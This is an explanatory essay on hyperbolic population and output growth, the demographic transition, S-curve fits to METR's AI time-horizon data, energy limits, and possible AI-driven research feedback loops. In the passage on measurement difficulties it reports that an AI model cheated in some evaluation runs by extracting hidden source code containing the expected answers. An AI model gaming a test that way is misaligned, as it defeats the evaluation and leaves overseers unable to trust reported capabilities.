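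The economist Javier Birchenall marked the anniversary in *Science* with *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026). In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Rocha credits Birchenall with recalling the model's originality, successes and eventual failure, but thinks the article misses the irony. Rocha, who discussed the forecast with von Foerster, says von Foerster wanted to show that extrapolating from past data fails for systems that can adapt, and to press people to act on population growth.

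If so, the forecast's failure supports his broader argument. It also counts against using any fitted curve, including Roodman's, as a forecast without checking whether the behaviour behind it has changed.

The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026). The population is still growing, partly because death rates have also fallen and partly because the large generations born in past decades are still having children. Some governments, such as China's, forced births down, but fertility also fell steeply in countries that never tried to reduce it.

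### How output stopped turning into people

In the first stage of the demographic transition, better food, sanitation and medicine keep more people alive while families stay large, so population grows very fast. In the second stage, families get smaller and growth slows.

The record growth of the 1960s came from the first stage, which many poor countries were going through at the same time. Part of the steep end of von Foerster's curve therefore reflected a one-time fall in death rates. Such a fall can't keep raising the growth rate, because death rates can't go below zero.

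The United Nations estimates that world fertility was 4.97 births per woman in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20. *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children* (James, 2026) reports that fertility peaked at about 5.3 in 1963 and is now about 2.2. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself in the long run, and the United Nations expects the world average to fall below replacement around 2050.

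Malthus would have expected the opposite, since the world grew much richer over this period. Economists and demographers have several explanations for the reversal:

- When fewer children die, parents need fewer births to end up with the family they want.
- When skilled work pays well, parents may prefer to have fewer children and spend more on each one's education. Galor and Weil's model relies on this choice.
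- When women can earn more, time spent raising children costs a family more in lost income.
- Contraception makes it easier to have only the children one wants, and pensions reduce the need for children as support in old age.

Lower child mortality can't fully explain the fall in births, because the number of surviving children per woman also fell. Around 1950, roughly a fifth of children died before the age of five, so about five births per woman meant about four survivors. Today fewer than 4% die that young, and 2.2 births mean about 2.1 survivors. Parents must also want smaller families than they used to, or be better able to have the families they want. The other explanations are hard to separate, since schooling, women's wages, contraception and pensions tended to spread together.

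Hyperbolic population growth could not have lasted much longer even without these choices. If every woman had eight surviving children and generations were 30 years apart, population would quadruple each generation, growing by about 4.7% a year. Von Foerster's formula predicts faster growth than that from around 2005. After that, technology could have kept accelerating only if each person did more research or if something other than people did research.

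### Why incomes kept growing by about 2%

Income per person in the leading economies kept rising steadily at about 2% a year even as population growth slowed. Charles Jones's explanation is that research effort kept growing while ideas got harder to find, and the two roughly cancelled out.

The equation is the general one from the third section, with p now standing for the number of researchers:

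A′/A = g p^m A^(−b)

Suppose p grows at a constant rate n. The growth rate of technology stays constant only if the rise in p^m exactly offsets the fall in A^(−b), which happens when

A′/A = mn/b

Growth also returns to this rate after a disturbance. If technology improves faster than mn/b for a while, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than research effort, and progress slows. If it improves more slowly, research effort grows faster than the difficulty, and progress speeds up.

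In the Malthusian economy, n was not constant, because faster progress made population grow faster. The demographic transition removed that response. The number of researchers now depends on family size, schooling and how many people go into research, and faster progress no longer raises it automatically. If faster progress speeds up population growth, growth accelerates as long as b is below a limit (2.5 in the third section's example). If it doesn't, any positive b leads to steady growth.

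Bloom and colleagues estimate that, in the US, research effort grows by 4.3% a year and b is 3.1. If m = 1, technology should then improve by about 1.4% a year. Firms also invest in more machines as technology improves, and in standard growth models this brings the growth of income per person to about 1.5 times that rate, or 2.1%. This is close to the observed rate, but it isn't an independent test, because Bloom and colleagues derived b from largely the same data.

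Roodman objected to this kind of explanation because US population growth fell by three-quarters while income growth hardly changed. Jones can answer that income growth depends on the number of researchers, which rose much faster than population because a growing share of people went into research. American firms can also use ideas from Europe and Asia.

But this answer implies that the steady growth was partly temporary. The share of people who do research can't rise above 100%, and people can't spend ever more of their lives in school. In a 2022 review, Jones attributed only about 0.3 percentage points of the recent 2% annual growth in the US to population growth. More than 80% of the growth came from changes that can't continue forever, such as more schooling, a larger share of workers in research, and better use of talent as barriers to women and black Americans fell. If nothing replaces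 these changes, growth should eventually slow to a small fraction of its recent rate.

### What happens if population shrinks

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones also used the same equation to show that if fertility stays below replacement, living standards level off while the population dwindles, a result he calls the "Empty Planet". If fertility stays above replacement, both population and living standards keep rising, which he calls the "Expanding Cosmos".

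Living standards level off because the total amount of research still to come is finite. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to only about 100 years of research at today's level. With a decline of 0.5% a year, the total is about 200 years' worth.

How much that research achieves depends on b. If research effort shrinks at a constant rate d, the equation gives

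final technology/present technology = (1 + b × g₀/(md))^(1/b)

where g₀ is the present growth rate of technology. With g₀ = 1.4%, b = 3.1, m = 1 and the same allowance for machines, income per person ends up about 2.2 times today's level if research effort falls by 1% a year, and 3.0 times if it falls by 0.5%. Without diminishing returns to research, the multiples would be about 8 and 67.

Fertility of about 1.5 births per woman would shrink the population by roughly 1% a year in the long run, and many rich countries are already at or below that level. But world fertility is still above replacement, and the share of people in research can rise for decades after population peaks. The result therefore describes what happens if current trends continue for a very long time, and is of little use for predicting growth over the next few decades.

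The weakest assumption is that low fertility lasts for centuries. Groups with large families may become a larger share of the population, or governments may find ways to help people have the children they want. But Jones warns that a society that waits too long may be unable to return to the Expanding Cosmos, even if it then adopts the best available policy.

Technology might also offset some of the loss. MIT's summary of Acemoglu, Autor, Beirne and Scott's *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026) emphasises technology and policy as well as demography, and cites China's heavy investment in robots. Robots that replace factory workers can raise output per person for a time. In Jones's model, however, they would not prevent stagnation unless machines also replaced some of the missing researchers.

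### A cut loop or the top of a very large S-curve?

In a 2019 essay, Scott Alexander argued that the acceleration ended because societies no longer had a reliable way to turn money into researchers. Industrial societies put much of their extra output into machines instead of people, and a tractor can replace farmhands but can't invent anything. Alexander credited most of the good ideas in the essay to Paul Christiano.

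In this account, total output continued its existing growth pattern through the Industrial Revolution. Technology began to improve faster than the population could grow, so incomes rose along with population. The acceleration could resume if something other than population growth, such as AI, turned output into more research.

Alexander's main evidence is a graph of how long world output took to double. He plotted the doubling times against the number of years before 2020, on logarithmic axes. Until around 1960, the points lie close to a straight line that implies a singularity in the early twenty-first century. After that, they depart from the line.

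The graph makes the break look cleaner than it was. Its logarithmic time axis ends in 2020, so the last few decades take up much of the width. A commenter redrew the graph to count back from 2050 or 2100 and found that a straight line could pass fairly close to the recent points too. Alexander also left out some of the data, and doubling times can't show periods when output fell. Growth has slowed since the 1960s, but the graph doesn't show that it had followed a single curve until then.

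The timing also counts against Alexander's explanation. A shortage of inventors can't explain why output growth stopped rising as early as the 1960s, because population was still growing by almost 2% a year in the 1970s and the number of researchers was growing faster than that. Some of the fast growth before 1973 was bound to end, since it came from Western Europe and Japan rebuilding after the war and adopting American methods. The missing link explains much better why growth hasn't accelerated in the half-century since, because research effort grew quickly but not at the rising rate that acceleration would have required.

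The rival reading is that population and output were on an S-curve all along and passed its midpoint in the 1960s. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) describes both acceleration and slowdown with a single equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to e^(Ky), where y is population. As population rises, growth speeds up if K is positive and slows down if K is negative. For small values of Ky, the equation approximates von Foerster's when K is positive and the logistic when K is negative.

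Zaccone and Trachenko, however, have to change K from 0.072 to −0.032 around 1970 to fit the record. Nothing in the equation causes the change, though they suggest that rising education may have. Even with a negative K, the equation has no ceiling, and it reaches about 74 billion people in 2260. They also predict that population could halve by 2064, but only by assuming that the Earth can support just 2 billion people and that this limit takes effect now. None of this shows that the world was approaching a natural ceiling when growth slowed.

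The way population growth slowed is hard to reconcile with a ceiling set by resources. If food or land had been running out, growth should have slowed first where they were scarcest, through hunger and early death. Instead, birth rates generally fell first in richer countries, while people there ate better and lived longer. Population may still level off because people prefer small families, and its path would then look like an S-curve.

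Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate, whereas on a logistic curve the growth rate would fall. World output growth has slowed since the 1960s, but slower population growth and the end of the post-war recovery account for much of the slowdown.

The evidence therefore favours the cut loop as the explanation for why the acceleration stopped. Growth could still slow from its present rate. In Jones's model, living standards level off if population shrinks, so a cut loop can itself produce an S-curve. The level at which that curve flattens depends on how much research people do, rather than on land or energy, so more researchers would raise it.

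Governments have tried to increase their populations directly. DeGeurin mentions tax incentives for new families in the United States and a proposal to give medals to women with six or more children. No rich country has returned to the fertility of the early 1960s, and any extra children born now would take more than twenty years to become researchers.

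## Can each technology level off while the whole keeps accelerating?

A total can keep accelerating while every technology behind it levels off, as long as new technologies keep arriving fast enough. Aircraft speed records rose through a series of S-curves, but they also show how such a series can end. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander attributes the record to three or four generations of engine, including propellers, turbojets and ramjets. Each improved until it reached its limits and a faster kind replaced it, so the propeller's limit was a poor guide to how fast aircraft would eventually fly.

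But the record has stood for decades at about 3,500 km/h, because there wasn't the economic or political will to develop anything faster. Rocket planes dropped from bombers flew twice as fast in the 1960s, but they don't count towards this record. So the levelling of one kind of engine was a poor guide to the record, which is itself a poor guide to what is physically possible.

### A ceiling that rises with growth

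Suppose each new technology doubles world output and then adds nothing more. If one arrives every 20 years, output grows by about 3.5% a year on average. If the gaps between arrivals keep halving, from 100 years to 50 to 25 and so on, output follows a hyperbolic path with B = 1, even though each technology levels off. In both cases, growth stops if new technologies stop arriving.

Joel Cohen, the mathematical biologist who explained the joke in von Foerster's date, published a model in 1995 in which growth itself raises the ceiling. He presented it in *Science*, alongside his book *How Many People Can the Earth Support?* A calculator from DASIL, a data-analysis lab at Grinnell College, gives the equations as

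P′ = rP(K − P)

K′ = cP′

The first equation is a logistic curve for population P with a ceiling K. In the second, each extra person raises K enough to support c more people, for instance by inventing something or clearing land. In the calculator, the two equations are named after Malthus and the Marquis de Condorcet, who was far more hopeful than Malthus about what human reason could achieve.

Since K rises by c for every unit that P rises, the room left under the ceiling is

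K − P = (K₀ − P₀) + (c − 1)(P − P₀)

where K₀ and P₀ are the starting values. The growth rate is r times this room. If c is above 1, the room widens as population grows, and growth speeds up. If c is exactly 1, the room stays the same and growth is exponential. If c is below 1, the room shrinks until population meets its ceiling at P₀ + (K₀ − P₀)/(1 − c).

The table starts with 1 billion people and a ceiling of 2 billion, and sets r so that population grows by 1% a year at first.

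| c | Growth rate at 2 billion people | Growth rate at 10 billion people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | never gets there | levels off at 2 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | never gets there | levels off at 3 billion |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.1% | levels off at 11 billion |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 1.1% | 1.9% | infinite after 256 years |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 5.5% | infinite after 139 years |

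The rows for c = 0.9 and c = 1.1 look almost the same for a long time. Population takes 73 years to double with c = 0.9 and 66 years with c = 1.1, a difference too small to detect given the errors in any historical population series. Yet growth follows an S-curve when c is 0.9 and heads for a singularity when c is 1.1. The ceiling of the S-curve is also very sensitive to c, rising from 11 billion at c = 0.9 to 101 billion at c = 0.99.

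When c is above 1 and population is large, the growth rate is roughly proportional to population, as in Kremer's model. Both models therefore produce similar acceleration, but Cohen's shows more clearly that for it to continue, each addition to the population must keep raising the ceiling by more than its own size.

Cohen expected c to change. In another version of the model, c equals L/P, where L is a fixed number, so each extra person contributes less as the world fills up. Growth accelerates until population reaches L, then slows. *We’ve Seen Our Carrying Capacity … And It Is Us* (2014) reports that Cohen's model fits past population much better than a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling. Such a curve is easy to beat, because its growth rate can only fall, while the actual rate rose for thousands of years.

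A good fit also doesn't show that a ceiling caused the slowdown. According to DASIL's calculator page, the more likely cause is that rising incomes changed how many children people have, which agrees with the evidence on the demographic transition. Cohen's model is less useful here for explaining the 1960s than for its logic, in which growth's effect on the ceiling determines whether growth ends in an S-curve.

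### Cities and the pace of invention

Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues reached a more demanding conclusion in a 2007 article on cities in the United States, Europe and China. Klein (2007), in *The Growth of Cities*, gives the formula they fitted:

Y = Y₀N^β

N is a city's population, Y is something the city has or produces, and β measures how fast Y rises with N. *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (2008) lists many values of β, including 1.27 for new patents, 1.15 for GDP, 1.12 for wages and 0.83 for road surface. A city with twice the population of another therefore has about 2.4 times as many new patents and 2.2 times the GDP, but only 1.8 times the road surface.

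Bettencourt and colleagues then supposed that a city uses its output to maintain its people and to add more of them:

N′ = aN^β − mN

The constant m represents upkeep. Roodman later fitted the same equation to world output, with random shocks added and 1 + B in place of β. If β is above 1 and the city can cover its upkeep, growth is hyperbolic. No real city can follow the curve to the date when it reaches infinity. It would run short of resources and stall, or even collapse, unless a major innovation first changed the constants and started a new curve.

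Each new curve leaves less time than the last. When upkeep is small, the time to the singular date is proportional to N^(1−β). With β = 1.15, a city ten times larger has about 29% less time to find its next major innovation. SSTI, an American organisation that promotes science-based economic development, infers from the article that expanding cities may need to invest more and more in research to avoid economic collapse.

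That is a stronger requirement than a steady stream of inventions, and it fits the arithmetic above, in which output accelerated only because the gaps between technologies kept shrinking.

However, the exponents come from comparing different cities rather than tracking one city as it grows. Large cities may have more patents partly because inventors move there from smaller places, which does not add inventors to the world. Most cities also grow largely through migration. The exponent for GDP is therefore weak evidence about the scale effect in the world economy, since the world's population cannot grow through migration.

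### The S-curve fitted to AI

The strongest recent case that AI is near a ceiling is the S-curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted in February 2026 to METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. The time horizon is better suited to this question than a percentage test score, which must level off at 100% even if the underlying ability keeps growing.

Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised the squared errors in task length for 15 models. Their curve was off by about 5 minutes on average, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. But METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of task length, so it was not minimising errors in minutes.

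Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the influence on the fit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes. METR measured 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in the fit. If a curve misses both by 10%, the squared error for the newer model is about 1,600 times as large. The bend therefore depends on a few models from 2025.

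Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the errors aren't strictly comparable and that they tested the curve on the same models they used to fit it. With so few models, they had little choice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives another reason to be cautious about any logistic fit. METR saw no slowdown in the data, and without one the fitted ceiling is very unstable.

The fit implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. The fitted midpoint was in June 2025, two months before the release of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the implied ceiling was no higher than about four and a half hours.

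Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimates for the models that followed, as they stood in October 2026.

| Model | Released | Time horizon (hours) | 95% range (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 | 3.9–11.6 |
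| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 | 3.1–12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 |

All six estimates are above the ceiling, and for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, even the bottom of the range is above it. METR had published a figure for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, before the preprint appeared. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the American technology think tank FAI, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both released models in line with the exponential on the day the preprint appeared.

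Measurement became harder as the models improved. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in mid-2026, also cheated in some runs, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the runs with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

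In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress had continued past the supposed bend and was about twice as fast as the seven-month doubling that Ge and colleagues had questioned.

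Their second model, which multiplies an S-curve for the underlying language models by one for reasoning, held up somewhat longer. Its forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until about July 2026, when the trend would have reached roughly 6 hours. The reasoning curve was near its midpoint then, so the model's ceiling should be about twice as high, or 11 to 12 hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, and a working week is more than three times as long as that.

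Errors in the human task times are unlikely to account for either fit's failure. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Dividing Mythos Preview's horizon by 2.3 still leaves 7.6 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

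The trend is harder to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they find that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizon is a statistical estimate of difficulty, expressed in human hours. On another scale of difficulty, the same progress could look like a straight line or even an S-curve. World output also depends on measurement choices, but it is at least a total of things people buy and sell.

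AI may also be at different stages of progress on different tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful. The newest models were "borderline above the bar", though, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Slow progress on such tasks could hold back the whole economy even if the time horizon keeps rising (*What could hold growth down even with very capable AI?*).

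### What a product of S-curves can and cannot do

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem, which doesn't depend on how well their curves fit. They multiply k S-curves whose midpoints are evenly spaced in time:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α is the gap between midpoints, which must be at least 2. They show that the product grows exponentially at first and keeps growing while the individual curves flatten one by one. After the last midpoint, it levels off and stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

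The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each S-curve here starts growing at a rate of 1 and slows to zero around its midpoint. With five well-spaced curves, the product's growth rate starts near 5, drops to 4 after the first midpoint, then to 3, and reaches zero after the fifth.

So this product never accelerates, and its growth rate is highest at the start and only falls. Ge and colleagues note this decline, but it matters more for world history than for their argument, because the growth rate of world population rose over thousands of years. No product of this kind could reproduce that rise, however many curves it contained.

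The theorem has this result because all its technologies exist from the start. In history, new technologies arrived over time. Steam engines contributed nothing to growth in 5000 BCE but a great deal once they were in use. A new curve that starts from nothing and multiplies what is already there can raise the total's growth rate. Ge and colleagues' model of AI allows for this, since reasoning adds nothing until developers begin to train models for it.

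Ge and colleagues are right that continued growth needs a continuing supply of new technologies, because any finite list of saturating ones ends in a plateau. For growth to accelerate, new technologies must also come faster or matter more. We can't use the theorem to predict how long the supply will last. In the hyperbolic models, the supply comes from the economy itself, because more output supports more inventors. Ge and colleagues take the supply as given and leave it to experts in the field to judge whether there will be another breakthrough.

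Their explanation is also hard to refute without an independent way to recognise a breakthrough, because one can always attribute a halt in progress to the last S-curve saturating and continued progress to a new one. It becomes testable only when someone says in advance which developments would count as a new curve and how much each could add.

### How long do trends last?

In a reply published in May 2026, Alexander grants that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve but objects to the habit of assuming that the bend is happening now. Besides Ge and colleagues' fit, Alexander gives two older examples. The United Nations repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. The *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing.

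These examples show that people often predict too early that growth will level off, but Alexander chose them because they were wrong in that direction. Von Foerster's population curve was wrong in the opposite direction, and a 1970s forecast that airspeed records would keep rising would have been too. To learn how often people predict a leveling-off too early, someone would have to collect forecasts without knowing how they turned out.

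Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding what drives a trend. An engineer could have calculated the top speed of a ramjet, and an economist could have guessed that nobody would pay for its successor. For anyone who treats AI as a mystery, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. If AI's current trend began in 2019, it should last about seven more years under this rule, with a 22% chance of ending within two.

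The rule's estimate depends on when the trend began. The 22% is two years divided by nine, the seven years so far plus the next two. If the trend began with the first reasoning models in late 2024, it was less than two years old when Alexander wrote, and the rule gives a chance of over 50% that it would end within two more years. The rule is still useful against false confidence in either direction, because no plausible starting date makes an immediate end nearly certain.

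Extrapolation predicted AI progress in 2026 better than the S-curve did, though it predicted too little. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. Continuing the 2019–2025 trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. By November the leading models had reached about a working week, near the top of Cotra's range.

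### The distance to a physical ceiling

Nobody in this debate disputes that growth in a finite world has a ceiling. For energy, that ceiling can be roughly estimated. People use about 20 terawatts on average, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, or about 6,000 times as much. Energy use could therefore double between 12 and 13 times before it matched the sunlight absorbed.

Roodman's figures imply that world output has doubled between 15 and 16 times since farming began, around 10,000 BCE. If energy per unit of output stays fixed, output could double nearly as many times again before reaching this ceiling.

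| Limit on energy use | Multiple of current use | Doublings | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 60 | 6 | 140 | 16 |
| All the sunlight Earth absorbs | 6,000 | 12.6 | 290 | 33 |
| The Sun's whole output | 2 × 10¹³ | 44 | 1,030 | 117 |

The first row matters because of waste heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If fusion or fission plants produced 1% as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight, they would warm the planet somewhat less than a doubling of carbon dioxide does. Solar panels add much less heat, since most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the ground anyway, but they need land. A practical ceiling on Earth is therefore well below the second row. The third row would require collectors around the Sun, and nobody knows how quickly an economy could build them.

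Greater efficiency delays the second limit much longer when growth is slow. If energy per unit of output falls by 1% a year, an economy that grows by 3% reaches it after about 450 years instead of 290. At 30% growth, the same improvement delays it by little more than a year.

The ceiling set by sunlight would, by itself, allow nearly all of the acceleration on the illustrative curve in the first section. Output on that curve reaches the ceiling, 6,000 times its 2019 level, only about four months before the singular date. Other resources may well run short earlier, and in Roodman's simulation with depletable resources, the boom ends in collapse.

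In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky uses the point about finiteness to argue against the assumption that growth will continue at its present rate. At 2% a year, output would multiply by about 3 × 10⁷⁰ in 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably has fewer atoms than that, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Growth of 2% feels normal because it has lasted for generations, but it is very fast by historical standards and cannot last even as long as people have farmed.

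One objection is that value can grow without more material, since a better song needs no more atoms than a bad one. Karnofsky responds to this in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. One difficulty is that people will always need some food and energy. If output rose 10⁷⁰-fold while the supply of both stayed fixed, they would have to become such a tiny part of the economy that anyone with an ordinary income could buy the entire supply, which is hard to believe of anything scarce and necessary.

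Steady growth must therefore end, but finite resources don't determine how. *This Can't Go On* allows for stagnation, for an explosion that reaches the limits much sooner, and for collapse. These limits are also less urgent than they sound, because thousands of years is a very long time for an economic forecast, and even the energy ceiling is about three centuries away at 3% growth.

The S-curve argument is weakest when it infers a date for levelling off from the existence of a ceiling. The time needed to reach a ceiling depends on both its height and the speed of growth. If the ceiling is ten times higher than someone thought, reaching it takes 78 years longer at 3% annual growth, but 9 years longer at 30%. With a doubling every four months, about the recent pace of METR's time horizon, it takes just over a year longer.

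People who expect AI to level off soon could be right about the date and still badly underestimate the change. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months until it leveled off at a thousand times its present length, that would take a little over three years. By then AI could do projects that take one person about 20 years.

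## How could AI restart the acceleration?

AI could restart the acceleration if people could use economic output to build machines that do research. More output would then lead to more ideas, as it did when richer societies had more children. Earlier machines, such as tractors, didn't have this effect because they couldn't do research.

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy illustrates the claim with an imaginary robot that can do any task a person can do, for less money. The supply of labour is then the number of people plus the number of robots. An economy can increase that supply by investing in more robots, even if people have few children.

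The supply of machine researchers could be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. An AI system produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that lasts up to eight hours. Those figures imply a workforce of about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The calculation assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems. So far, AI does only part of this work (*What would show that growth is accelerating again, and what do the figures show?*).

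AI could create two feedback loops. One involves only software and could run very fast. The other involves factories, mines and power stations and matters more for gross world product.

### The software loop

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes how the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones

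put this into a single equation in 2019, in which a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on its current capability. Growth fades away if each gain makes the next one harder by more than it helps, but capability reaches infinity at a finite date if the help is greater.

The research equation from the third section splits this into two effects:

A′/A = g p^m A^(−b)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and p is the number of researchers. The exponent m measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so p is proportional to A, and

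A′/A = c A^(m−b)

where c is a constant. Growth accelerates if m is greater than b, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if m is smaller. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* borrows Ajeya Cotra's names for the two sides of this line, "foom" and "fizzle".

The table shows one case on each side of the line and one exactly on it. In all three, b is 1.01 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for AI training efficiency.

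| | m = 0.75 (months) | m = 1.01 (months) | m = 1.40 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second doubling | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Third doubling | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Ninth doubling | 19 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| All nine together | 93 | 41 | 17 |

The last column uses Chan and colleagues' preferred values. About 17 months after AI takes over all the research, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The calculation leaves out any immediate jump from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones.

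A fizzle can still be a large change. With m = 0.75, software becomes 512 times as efficient in under eight years.

For given values of m and b, this loop is harder to sustain than Kremer's Malthusian one. In the third section's example, doubling technology let the land support 5.7 times as many people, so growth accelerated for any b below 2.5 if m was 1. Doubling the efficiency of software supports only twice as many AI researchers, which lowers the limit on b to 1. With the b of 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole American economy, progress in the software loop would slow down. The case for an explosion depends on AI software being much easier to improve than technology in general.

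### Are the returns high enough?

Researchers summarise the balance by the ratio m/b, which must be above 1 for growth to accelerate. The sixth section's formula for steady growth gives a way to estimate it. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, technology improves at rate mn/b, so dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research workforce gives m/b.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide 90% ranges of 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

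Chan and colleagues' m of 1.40, an average from these three fields, looks odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work should push m below 1. But the value of m affects the speed of the explosion more than whether it happens. If m is really 1 and the ratio is still about 1.4, then b is about 0.7, and progress becomes ten times as fast after 23 months instead of 17.

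A more worrying problem is that AI companies were rapidly adding chips during the years these estimates cover. Some software advances help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains only when developers train with a lot of computing power. Attributing all such gains to researchers makes an estimate too high for a world in which the number of chips is fixed.

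Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. They also treat making AI researchers better as equivalent to adding more of them, although perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. The count of researchers is also poor, because Ho and Whitfill had to use the number of people who published papers in each field.

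In a note on their paper about AI that improves AI, two researchers at METR (2026) name the same link as the most uncertain one, which is how much faster algorithms improve when models get better. They call their numerical estimates very loose, but they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems fair, because the central estimates favour acceleration but the known errors are large enough to put the true ratio on either side of 1.

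### Delays and crowding

In the equation, improvements feed back instantly, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord shows that if each cycle of improvement takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many cycles can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so growth can accelerate forever without a singularity. A singularity would require the cycles to shorten towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period.

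The delay prevents efficiency from becoming infinite, but it may matter less in practice than this suggests. If software improves only in steps of three months, with m and b as in the last column of the table, its efficiency reaches about 350 times the starting level after 21 months, compared with 17 months without the delay.

Crowding could matter more. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that the standard equation sets no upper limit on how fast technology can improve if enough researchers work at once. Yet no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

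Better tools raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time. Trammell therefore adds the growth of these tools to the model and gets three cases:

- If the tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual result holds.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

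Hardly anyone has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and comparing how far they get in a fixed time. Copies of one AI system can share code and experimental records without years of training, so they should be easier to coordinate than people. But the copies also tend to share biases, so they are more likely to all miss the same thing.

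Even if the loop accelerates, it can't keep accelerating for long on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues expect m/b to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches the limits of what the hardware can do. So the S-curve argument is probably right that progress in AI software will level off in the end, but nobody knows how good the software would get first.

### The whole-economy loop

The second loop doesn't need AI to improve itself. In ordinary growth models, adding machines to a fixed number of workers brings smaller and smaller gains, because there is nobody to use the extra machines. If machines can do everything workers do, that limit disappears, and doubling the machines doubles output:

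Y = AK

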